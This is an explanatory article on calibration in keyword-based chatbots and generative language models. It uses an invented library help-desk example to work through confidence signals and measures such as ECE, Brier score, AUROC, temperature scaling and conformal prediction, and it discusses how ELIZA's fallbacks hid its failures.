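# Confidence and calibration in keyword-based and generative language systems

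## How keyword systems and text generators answer, and what confidence means in each

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a source of answers appears to be and how often its answers are right. Statisticians and weather forecasters studied it long before anyone applied it to programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Such programs come in two main designs. A keyword system matches words in the question to pick a reply that somebody wrote beforehand. A generator, the kind of neural language model behind ChatGPT and Claude, composes a new reply one word or word piece at a time. Both make mistakes, and both produce numbers that look like degrees of certainty. Whether those numbers can help identify wrong answers depends on what each one measures.

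### Matching a question to a prepared reply

Suppose a visitor to a public library's online help desk types, "Can I bring back a book my dog chewed?" The library (invented, like all its numbers below) has prepared replies. The reply about returns is that books can go back to any branch until the due date. The reply about damage is that the borrower pays for a new copy. The visitor needs the damage reply.

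The oldest way to pick a reply is a handwritten rule. ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, used word patterns. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a more practical pattern, which maps "wake me up", "set an alarm" or "get me up" to an assistant's alarm function. Suppose the library's returns rule looks for "bring", "back" and "book", and its damage rule looks for "book" plus any of "damaged", "torn" or "wet". If a message about a chewed book contains all three returns words, the returns rule scores 1.0. The damage rule matches only one of its two items and scores 0.5, because "chewed" isn't on its list. The program therefore sends the returns reply, which is wrong despite its perfect score.

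A classifier with learned word weights replaces the librarian's lists with statistics. The library collects old questions and labels each with the right reply, and a training procedure then gives every word a weight for every reply, high where the two tend to occur together. For a new question the program adds up the weights. Suppose the words of the dog question total 3.0 for returns, 1.0 for damage and 0.0 for opening hours (ignore the other replies). "Chewed" adds nothing to any total, since no old question contained it. The classifier then converts the totals into shares with a function called softmax, which raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

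$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of reply $i$ and $p_i$ its share. Returns gets 84%, damage 11% and opening hours 4%.

That 84% is a share among the available replies, and softmax makes the shares add up to 100% whether or not any reply fits. If the library deletes its damage reply, the dog question becomes an out-of-scope query, meaning an input with no suitable prepared answer. The share for the returns reply then rises to 95%, so the system looks more confident even though it has lost the only correct reply.

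Neural intent classifiers also pick from a fixed list, but they do not depend on particular words. An "intent" is what the user is trying to do, such as returning a book. In the typical design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the words pass through a pretrained neural network, and a softmax at the end gives each intent a share of 100%. The network represents words as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so "chewed" can have a list close to that of "torn" even if no library question ever contained it. This gives the classifier a fair chance of finding the damage reply. As before, though, the softmax divides the full 100% among whatever intents exist.

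Commercial products usually mix these methods and sell them all as intent matching. Google Cloud's *Intent matching* describes how Dialogflow, the company's chatbot platform, runs a rule-based grammar matcher and a machine-learning matcher on the same input and takes the better result. According to Google Cloud's *Intent settings*, a developer can also switch off the machine learning for a single intent. Because the methods are mixed, the scores can mean different things. *Interpretation results*, from the speech-software company Nuance, describes confidence levels as estimates of the probability that an interpretation is correct, yet typed text that exactly matches a training sample gets a score of 1.0 and the label "GRAMMAR". LeadDesk, which sells customer-service software, has a keyword score that can't be a probability because it can exceed 1, as in its worked example of 1.21. A bare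 score of 0.9 from one of these products could therefore be an estimated chance of being right or little more than a count of matching words.

### Writing an answer token by token

A generator builds its reply piece by piece instead of choosing from a list. Jurafsky and Martin define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the question, along with any standing instructions from the operator, and computes a raw score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

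In this example, the generator has so far written "Yes, but you will have to pay a damage fee of £" in reply to the library's visitor. Four candidates for the next word are enough to show the arithmetic, though a real vocabulary is enormous.

| Next token | Raw score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
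| 15 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The program could always take the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding, but Jurafsky and Martin note that this gives generic and often repetitive text. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. With the figures in the third column, about half of the visitors whose answer reached this point would read "£10", and more than a quarter would read "£5". Each odd token is unlikely, but there are so many that pure sampling picks them often enough to produce weird sentences. The usual remedy is temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the leading candidates. In the last column, this raises "10" from 0.51 to 0.72 without adding any information about library fees.

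All four candidates are false, because this library charges the price of a new copy and has no flat fee. The answer went wrong a few tokens earlier, at "a damage fee of", after which an amount of money is the natural continuation. Each token probability is conditional on the text so far, including any errors in it. The finished sentence is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement from a generator. The generator's 0.51 applies only to two characters in the middle of a sentence, whereas the classifier's 84% applied to a complete reply with a definite meaning.

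Developers build a generator in stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in vast amounts of text. A base model can continue text but may not do what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a case in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about gravity. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example instructions with good responses, ratings of competing answers by people or other models, and automatic rewards in subjects where software can check the result, such as mathematics.

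### Where confidence might be read

Confidence here means any number or wording that someone takes as the chance that an answer is correct. A keyword system has one obvious candidate, the match score, while a generator has several, which can imply different chances for the same answer.

Token probabilities come with every generated answer, although not every provider lets outsiders see them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard way to combine them, which is to multiply:

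$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $T$ its length in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.12, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which brings the figure back to 0.9. But the root averages over all the tokens, and most of them are there for grammar, so one uncertain token has little effect even when it carries the key fact. If nineteen tokens of the library reply have probability 0.99 and the "10" that states the fee has 0.51, the length-adjusted confidence is 0.96.

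Repeated samples avoid that problem. If the generator is asked the dog question ten times, and five replies give £10, three give £5 and two give £25, the most common answer has a share of 5 out of 10. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this share as a confidence score, called self-consistency. The method needs only the text of the replies, but a generator that had learned a widespread false claim about library fees would repeat it in all ten. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges that agreement does not guarantee correctness, and points to a proposal by Zhang and colleagues to compare answers across different models, which often make different errors.

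Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between the question and the next-token scores. A researcher with access to them can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer is correct. Probabilities, repeated samples and activations may all provide an internal signal, meaning information about likely correctness that someone can extract from the model even if the answer expresses no doubt.

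A generator can also state its confidence in its output, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or as a hedge ("this may vary by branch"). The "80" is a token produced by the same loop as the "£10", and nothing in the loop ties it to the other signals, even though it looks like a report of the model's internal state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence and the other signals differ in practice. Under simple prompting, small instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (trained numbers in the network) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Miao and Ungar, whom the same paper cites, found that the activations encode calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions.

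Researchers haven't settled which of these signals should be called confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists comparisons with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that any evaluation should declare which signal it tests. They also note that users see only text, so a well-calibrated token probability doesn't help the library's visitor unless the wording conveys some of it.

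### Calibration, discrimination, overconfidence and abstention

The standard example of calibration is a weather forecaster, which Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician A. P. Dawid in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so rain on a single day can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong.

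Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless, as Kalai and Vempala remark of anyone who always quotes the yearly average. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to the cases that turn out positive than to those that don't. Suppose a second forecaster says 60% before every rainy day and 50% before every dry one. His discrimination is perfect, but he is badly calibrated, because it rains on all of his 60% days and none of his 50% days. For a system that answers questions, the positive cases are the correct answers, so discrimination measures how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

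Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. If the library's classifier averages 84% confidence over a thousand questions and gets 700 of them right, it is overconfident by 14 percentage points. This figure doesn't show which 300 answers were wrong.

Abstention means declining to answer. A generator abstains by producing "I don't know" or something like it. A keyword system or intent classifier usually abstains when its best score falls below a set threshold, sending a fallback reply such as a request to rephrase. *A Comparison of Natural Language Understanding Platforms for Chatbots in Software Engineering* (Abdellatif, Badran and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A programmer types "Fix ticket 8983?", the top intent scores 0.06, and the chatbot asks for another wording. The second attempt, "Which commit fixed the bug ticket 8983?", scores 0.85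 and gets an answer. Raising the threshold reduces replies to unclear questions but makes people rephrase more questions that were fine. Jurafsky and Martin describe spoken systems with three thresholds, which separate rejecting an input, asking the user to confirm it, confirming it in passing and simply going ahead. Developers using Microsoft Azure can also make a system abstain by supplying examples of unwanted questions for its *none intent*, and inputs that resemble them go to a "None" category.

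A threshold requires discrimination, meaning that scores separate correct replies from wrong ones, but it doesn't require calibration. If the library's correct replies always scored above 0.4 and its wrong ones below, a cut at 0.4 would separate them perfectly, even if a score of 0.4 didn't mean a 40% chance of being correct. In the dog example, the returns reply scores higher than some correct replies, so no threshold can send it to fallback and still let those replies through. Calibration matters when a person or another program reads the score as a probability, as a visitor would on seeing "84% sure" beside the reply.

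### Four views and two questions

Researchers disagree about how well these systems signal uncertainty and why they sometimes fail to express it. Some think keyword systems have the advantage, because a question they cannot match produces a low score and a visible fallback. Some argue that a generator's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, not whether it is true. Others disagree, arguing that a generator's probabilities, repeated answers or activations do contain a usable signal of its errors. A fourth group attributes the failure to training and scoring, which reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know".

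These views differ on whether a generator's internal confidence signal tracks the truth or only the consistency of the model's own answers. They also differ on whether any of the model's uncertainty reaches the reader.

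## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, researchers need a set of questions with known answers and a record of the system's confidence in each answer and whether it was right. They have built many measures from these data. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 for classifiers and object detectors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already contain what the measures need, but they found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

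Most evaluations of calibration use a few measures, which can rank the same systems differently. For example, three hypothetical systems answer the same ten questions and each gets six right, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

| System | Confidence on its six right answers | Confidence on its four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on three, 0.6 on three | 0.9 on two, 0.6 on two |
| B | 0.6 on all six | 0.6 on all four |
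| C | 0.99 on all six | 0.95 on all four |

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To make a reliability diagram, the evaluator groups answers with similar confidence into bins and plots one point per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. System A has one point on the diagonal (confidence 0.6, accuracy 0.6) and one well below it (confidence 0.9, accuracy 0.6).

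Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ that bin's accuracy and average confidence. With ten bins of equal width, half of A's answers have a gap of 0.3 and half have none, so its ECE is 0.15. B's answers are all in one bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. C's answers are all in the top bin, with an average confidence of 0.974 and an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is 0.374.

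B is perfect by this measure, and C is the worst of the three. But B gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, right or wrong, like the forecaster who always quotes the yearly average, so its confidence can't be used to identify errors.

This can happen with real systems too. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier that was right on 85% of 40,000 test pictures and replaced all its confidence values with a single number, its accuracy on 10,000 other pictures. ECE fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, far below the 2.6% that a standard correction achieved. The classifier's answers hadn't changed, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have shown the same accuracy and a large improvement in calibration. Switching to another calibration measure wouldn't have helped. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration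 Measure* (2025) reports that under every calibration measure known until then, always predicting the average rate can score at least as well as giving the true probabilities.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score compares each confidence value $c_i$ with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

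Lower scores are better. For B, the six right answers score $0.4^2 = 0.16$ each and the four wrong ones score $0.6^2 = 0.36$ each, for an average of 0.24. A scores 0.285 and C scores 0.361.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.6 gets an average score of 0.24, and a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.33.

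Log loss is also proper. It charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

The two rules differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer at 0.95 confidence receives a penalty of 0.90 under Brier and 3.0 under log loss. At a confidence of exactly 1, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log loss is infinite. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) treats the maximum of 1 as a weakness of both Brier and ECE, since neither penalizes extreme errors severely. Lane warns of the opposite problem with log loss, where one mislabelled question can dominate the score for a whole test. In the experiment by Chidambaram and Ge, log loss did reveal the constant confidence value, rising from 0.65 to 1.45.

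Lane gives the decomposition of a proper score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is how far the accuracy of each confidence group is from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and for all three systems it is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$.

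| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.045 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.285 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.361 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.361 |

C has the worst total and the only useful confidence score. Its resolution is as high as it can be, because all its answers at 0.99 are right and all those at 0.95 are wrong. The whole of its Brier score comes from the numbers attached to those two groups. (The split only helps when several answers share the same confidence, which is common with human forecasters and rarer with software.)

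### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a graph, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the number as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that you would win, with a tie counted as half a win:

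$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A gives the right answer higher confidence in 6 pairs, lower confidence in 6 and equal confidence in 12. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. B gives both answers equal confidence in all 24 pairs, so it also gets 0.5. C gives the right answer higher confidence in all 24 and gets 1.

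AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works on a keyword score that can exceed 1, whereas ECE makes sense only for a number meant as a probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* objects for the same reason to computing ECE from token probabilities, which need not be probabilities of being correct.

AUROC also ignores how often the system is right. A developer who wants to know what happens when the system declines its doubtful questions can use the risk-coverage curve. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, define its two axes. Coverage is the share of questions with confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$, the ones that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those:

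$$\text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } c \ge \tau}{\text{all answers with } c \ge \tau}$$

With a threshold of 0.97, C answers six questions and makes no errors. With a threshold of 0.9, A answers five and gets two wrong, so abstaining on half the questions leaves its error rate unchanged at 40%. B answers either all the questions or none, whatever the threshold.

The area under this curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For C, the error rate is zero over the six most confident answers, then rises to 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10 as the four wrong answers are added. These ten rates average 0.113. A and B both get 0.4 on average if ties are broken at random.

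| Measure | A | B | C | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0.374 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.285 | 0.24 | 0.361 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.113 | 0 |

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. In a ten-question test, an error at the top of the confidence ranking adds 0.29 to AURC, while one at the bottom adds 0.01. Their replacement metric narrows this gap by dividing the accepted errors by all questions instead of only the answered ones. Whether AURC's weighting is a flaw probably depends on the use, since a hospital, for example, might want confident errors to dominate the score.

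### Where expected calibration error goes wrong

ECE is still the main number usually reported, so its defects matter more than those of rarer measures. Its value depends on the choice of bins. With twenty bins instead of ten, C's two confidence values fall into separate bins and its ECE moves from 0.374 to 0.386. That change is small, but binning can cause worse problems. In a toy example with nine answers in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), going from five bins to ten leaves half the bins empty and two with a single answer each. Binning is also awkward for language models because they often state round numbers or complete certainty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins and adds an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1.0. It also reports overconfidence separately, since ECE's absolute values hide the direction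 of the error.

Errors inside a bin can cancel out. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a single bin in which half the cases have confidence 0.35 and half have 0.65, while the true rate is 0.5 for all of them. The bin's average confidence is 0.5, so its contribution to ECE is zero, though every case is off by 0.15.

Small samples have the opposite effect and can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose B's answers really do have a 60% chance of being right. In a ten-question test, B will get exactly six right only about a quarter of the time. Any other score, such as five or eight, counts as miscalibration, and because ECE takes absolute values, scores above and below six don't cancel out over repeated tests. B's ECE therefore averages 0.12 over many such tests, even though its true calibration error is zero. With a thousand questions, the average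 falls to about 0.012.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same effect at a realistic scale. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, each with 200 cases and 15 bins, and ECE was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to distinguish a good correction from a very good one. For ten image classifiers, they compared the correction method chosen using ECE with the one chosen using a more careful estimate. The choices matched for three classifiers. They matched for seven when ECE was calculated with equal numbers of answers per bin and the number of bins was chosen from the data.

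Some researchers fit a smooth curve instead of using bins. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports one such measure, SmoothECE, alongside binned ECE. But according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE's squared variant from finite data without making assumptions about the data. A difference of a point or two of ECE between two systems, on a few hundred questions, is therefore weak evidence that their calibration differs. Reporting ECE with a proper score and AUROC makes the results much harder to misread.

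### Grading free text

All these formulas assume that each answer has already been marked right or wrong. This is nearly true for a keyword system, because a librarian can mark in advance which prepared reply suits each test question. It is also true for a generator on some tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list exact matches for short-answer questions, test programs for code, and checks of the final result in mathematics. For other tasks, many different replies may be acceptable, so a person or another model has to judge each one.

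Grading errors distort calibration figures. Suppose a generator always reports 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time. If the grader wrongly rejects one in ten of its correct answers, perhaps because they are worded differently from the reference answer, measured accuracy drops to 81%. The generator then looks overconfident by nine points solely because of grading errors.

Confidence in a long answer can refer to the whole answer or to each claim in it. The library generator's reply, "Yes, but you will have to pay a damage fee of £10", contains three claims: the library will take the book, the borrower must pay, and the charge is a flat £10. Two are true. A strict grader marks the whole reply wrong, while a grader who scores each claim gives it two out of three. A stated confidence of 67% would be far too high under the first scheme and about right under the second. The difference grows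 with the number of claims. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, a reply with three claims is entirely correct 73% of the time, and one with ten claims only 35% of the time.

Claim-by-claim grading suits long answers better, but someone must decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and each claim needs its own confidence value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard defining confidence and correctness for open-ended text as an unsolved research problem. As a result, most of the reliable figures on language-model calibration come from short answers and multiple-choice tests, although most people use these systems in other ways.

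### Correcting confidence with temperature scaling

An evaluator who has measured a gap between confidence and accuracy may be able to correct it without retraining the system. The best-known method comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A 2005 study had found that neural networks were generally well calibrated on two-way classification. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on sorting pictures into 100 categories. The smaller network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence exceeded the smaller network's by more than its accuracy did.

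Guo and colleagues suggested a cause for this but didn't claim to have proved it. Training minimises log loss, and a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them. Late in one training run, log loss on new pictures got worse even though the error rate improved from 29% to 27%, because the network's probabilities were becoming less reliable.

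Their remedy, temperature scaling, uses the same division of raw scores that makes a generator's sampling more or less varied. Here a developer uses it to adjust the confidence, as follows:

1. Train the classifier and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on a validation set, meaning labelled questions that it did not train on, and keep the raw scores.
3. Find the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss when every raw score is divided by $T$ before the softmax.
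4. Divide the raw scores of all later questions by the same $T$.

A temperature above 1 lowers the largest share. In the library's dog question, $T = 1.6$ lowers returns from 84% to 69%, and raises damage to 20% and opening hours to 11%. A confidence of 69% would be about right for a classifier with 70% accuracy. The visitor still gets the wrong reply, because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change which one is highest.

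Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network. Among text classifiers, it cut ECE from 8.0% to 4.1% for one that sorted newsgroup posts, but a news classifier's already low ECE rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable parameters fit chance patterns in the validation set and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling alone doesn't repair system C. The method works on the logit, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 4.60 for a confidence of 0.99 and 2.94 for 0.95. Dividing positive numbers leaves them positive, and a positive logit always means a confidence above 0.5. The best temperature for C gives about 0.72 to the right answers and 0.65 to the wrong ones. An older method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logit by a number $a$ and also adds a number $b$. For right-or-wrong scores, as *The Hitchhiker's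 Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$. With $a = 4$ and $b = -15$, C's 0.99 becomes 0.97 and its 0.95 becomes 0.04. ECE drops to 0.035 and AUROC stays at 1. (In practice the developer would fit $a$ and $b$ on separate questions and not on the ten in the test.)

Rescaling with such a formula can fix poor calibration, but it can't add discrimination that the original scores lack. It can't help B, because it would turn ten identical values into ten other identical values. A's answers at 0.9 are right exactly as often as its answers at 0.6, so the best correction gives 0.6 to everything, which makes A's scores the same as B's.

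A correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Guo and colleagues assume that the validation questions and later ones come from the same distribution, roughly the same mix of topics and difficulty. In tests by Michael and colleagues, language models tended to be overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction fitted to one kind may not suit the other. Suppose a model averages 85% confidence on a hard set but gets 70% right, and a developer fits a correction that lowers its average confidence to 70%. On an easy set, the model again averages 85% confidence but gets 95% right, and the same correction widens the gap from 10 points to 25. A single temperature can't both lower confidence on the hard set and raise it on the easy one.

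### The guarantee of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the confidence score unchanged and returns a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set will contain the right answer. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) uses such sets to decide when a chatbot should ask its user a clarifying question.

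Suppose the library wants the right reply to be in the set at least 90% of the time. It first collects a calibration set of, say, 99 past questions with known correct replies. For each question it computes a "nonconformity score", which is 1 minus the share that the classifier gave to the *correct* reply. A high score means that the classifier did badly. The library sorts the 99 scores from low to high and takes the 90th as its cutoff. In general, for $n$ questions and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cutoff $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounded up to a whole number. For a new question $x$, the set includes every reply $y$ whose score is no higher than the cutoff:

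$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

If the cutoff is 0.90, a reply needs a share of at least 10% to be in the set. For the dog question, the set includes returns (84%) and damage (11%) but not opening hours (4%). The program can then ask whether the visitor means returning a book or reporting damage.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, the score of its correct reply is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct reply. The classifier's shares don't have to be calibrated, or even sensible, for this to hold. The guarantee also holds for a classifier with poor discrimination, but that classifier's sets are too large to narrow anything down.

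The 90% guarantee is an average over all questions. If 80% of a library's questions are routine, the set could include the right reply for all of those and only half of the rest, and still reach 90% overall. A visitor with an unusual question therefore can't assume a 90% chance that the set includes the right reply.

It also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new question could swap places with any question in the calibration set without changing the probabilities. If the library starts lending tools and visitors ask about drills, the old 99 questions no longer represent the new ones and the guarantee no longer holds. A set of prepared replies also cannot contain the right answer to an out-of-scope query. Generators pose a more basic difficulty because this version of the method checks every candidate answer against the cutoff. That is feasible for a classifier, which has a short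 list of candidates, but a generator can produce far more replies than any program could check.

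## The view that keyword systems show when they do not understand

The argument for keyword systems starts from the fact that they can't make up sentences. Somebody wrote every reply in advance and had the chance to check it, so a library's program will never quote a £10 damage fee unless a librarian typed one in. When the program picks the wrong reply, the visitor reads a true statement about the wrong subject. Someone who asks about a chewed book and is told that books can be returned to any branch has at least some chance of noticing the mismatch.

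A keyword system also has an explicit fallback reply for when it cannot answer. The developer can look up any message's score, see which words produced it and change the threshold. *Evaluation and Improvement of Chatbot Text Classification Data Quality* (Kuksenok and Martyniv, 2019) describes about a dozen recruitment chatbots that work this way. All their replies come from a bank that the client's recruiters manage. When confidence is too low, a human answers, and the recruiters can review the automatic answers afterwards.

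Keyword systems clearly don't invent text. It is less certain that they give up at the right moments, because that requires the score to be low when the program has misread the question.

### ELIZA and its stock replies

ELIZA had a fallback as early as 1966, and Weizenbaum (1966) explains the program in enough detail to follow by hand.

1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. It finds "you". It also swaps the first and second person as it goes, which turns the sentence into "I are very helpful".
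2. If it finds several keywords, it works on the one with the highest rank, a number set by the author of the script. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so the reply can be "Who in particular are you thinking of".
3. It tries the keyword's templates in order. The first template for "you" needs the words "I remind you of" and fails. The second needs "I are" and fits, with "very helpful" left over.
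4. A reassembly rule attached to that template builds the reply by putting "What makes you think I am" in front of the leftover words. The next time the same template fits, the program uses the next rule on its list, so that the conversation doesn't repeat itself.

The procedure would be the same if the user had typed "You are very purple". It has nothing like a confidence score, since the ranks only record which words the author thought important.

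If the sentence contains no keyword, the program uses a reserved entry called NONE, which every script had to include. Weizenbaum's example responses for this entry are "Please go on", "That's very interesting" and "I see". The program has unambiguously detected its failure, because its list of keywords is empty, but the user may get a reply such as "I see", which suggests that it understood.

A second mechanism, called MEMORY, hid the failure even better. When a sentence's main keyword was "my", the program stored a reworded copy of the sentence, which it could use later when nothing matched. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do "with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program almost certainly produced this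 question because it had found no keyword in her message, even though it reads like a therapist's insight.

Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's principal objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that an effective system would have to reveal it instead. He had chosen the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist who says "Tell me about boats" doesn't appear ignorant of boats. So a fallback reply reveals a failure to understand only if its author words it to do this. Modern chatbots' fallbacks mostly do, like the one that asked a programmer to rephrase in the example from Abdellatif and colleagues. But such wording helps only when the program detects the failure, and word matching often succeeds on sentences that the program has misread.

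### Three words and one clue

A keyword match shows that certain words are present. IBM Watson, one of the four chatbot platforms that Abdellatif and colleagues compared, mistook the ordinary words "to" and "a" in developers' questions for the files To.java and A.java. Its F1 score for finding file names, which combines precision (the share of reported file names that were right) with recall (the share of real file names that it found), was 15.9%. It scored 100% for ticket numbers, which don't look like ordinary words.

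Learned word weights have a subtler problem, which a classifier called naive Bayes shows most clearly. It multiplies the evidence from each word as if the words were independent of one another:

$$\frac{P(\text{returns} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{damage} \mid \text{question})} = \frac{P(\text{returns})}{P(\text{damage})} \times \prod_j \frac{P(w_j \mid \text{returns})}{P(w_j \mid \text{damage})}$$

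The last term has one factor for each word $w_j$ in the question. Suppose the library used to get equal numbers of questions about returns and damage, and that "bring", "back" and "book" are each nine times as likely in a question about returns. For the visitor whose dog chewed a book, the odds in favour of returns are then $9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if people nearly always use the three words together, in phrases like "bring back a book", the second and third add almost no evidence to the first, and the odds should be about 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. "Chewed" is still an unknown word, so it affects neither figure.

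*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) describes the same error in its simplest form, where the classifier counts a duplicated piece of evidence twice. Domingos and Pazzani wanted to explain why such a crude method works so well. In their tests on 28 data sets, it averaged 79.1% accuracy, ahead of three more sophisticated methods, even though many of the data sets contained strongly related attributes. They explain that the classifier only has to rank the right class first. If the true probability of a class is 0.51 and the classifier estimates 0.99, the estimate is terrible but the choice is still the best one. A developer who looks only at accuracy will therefore not notice such errors in the scores.

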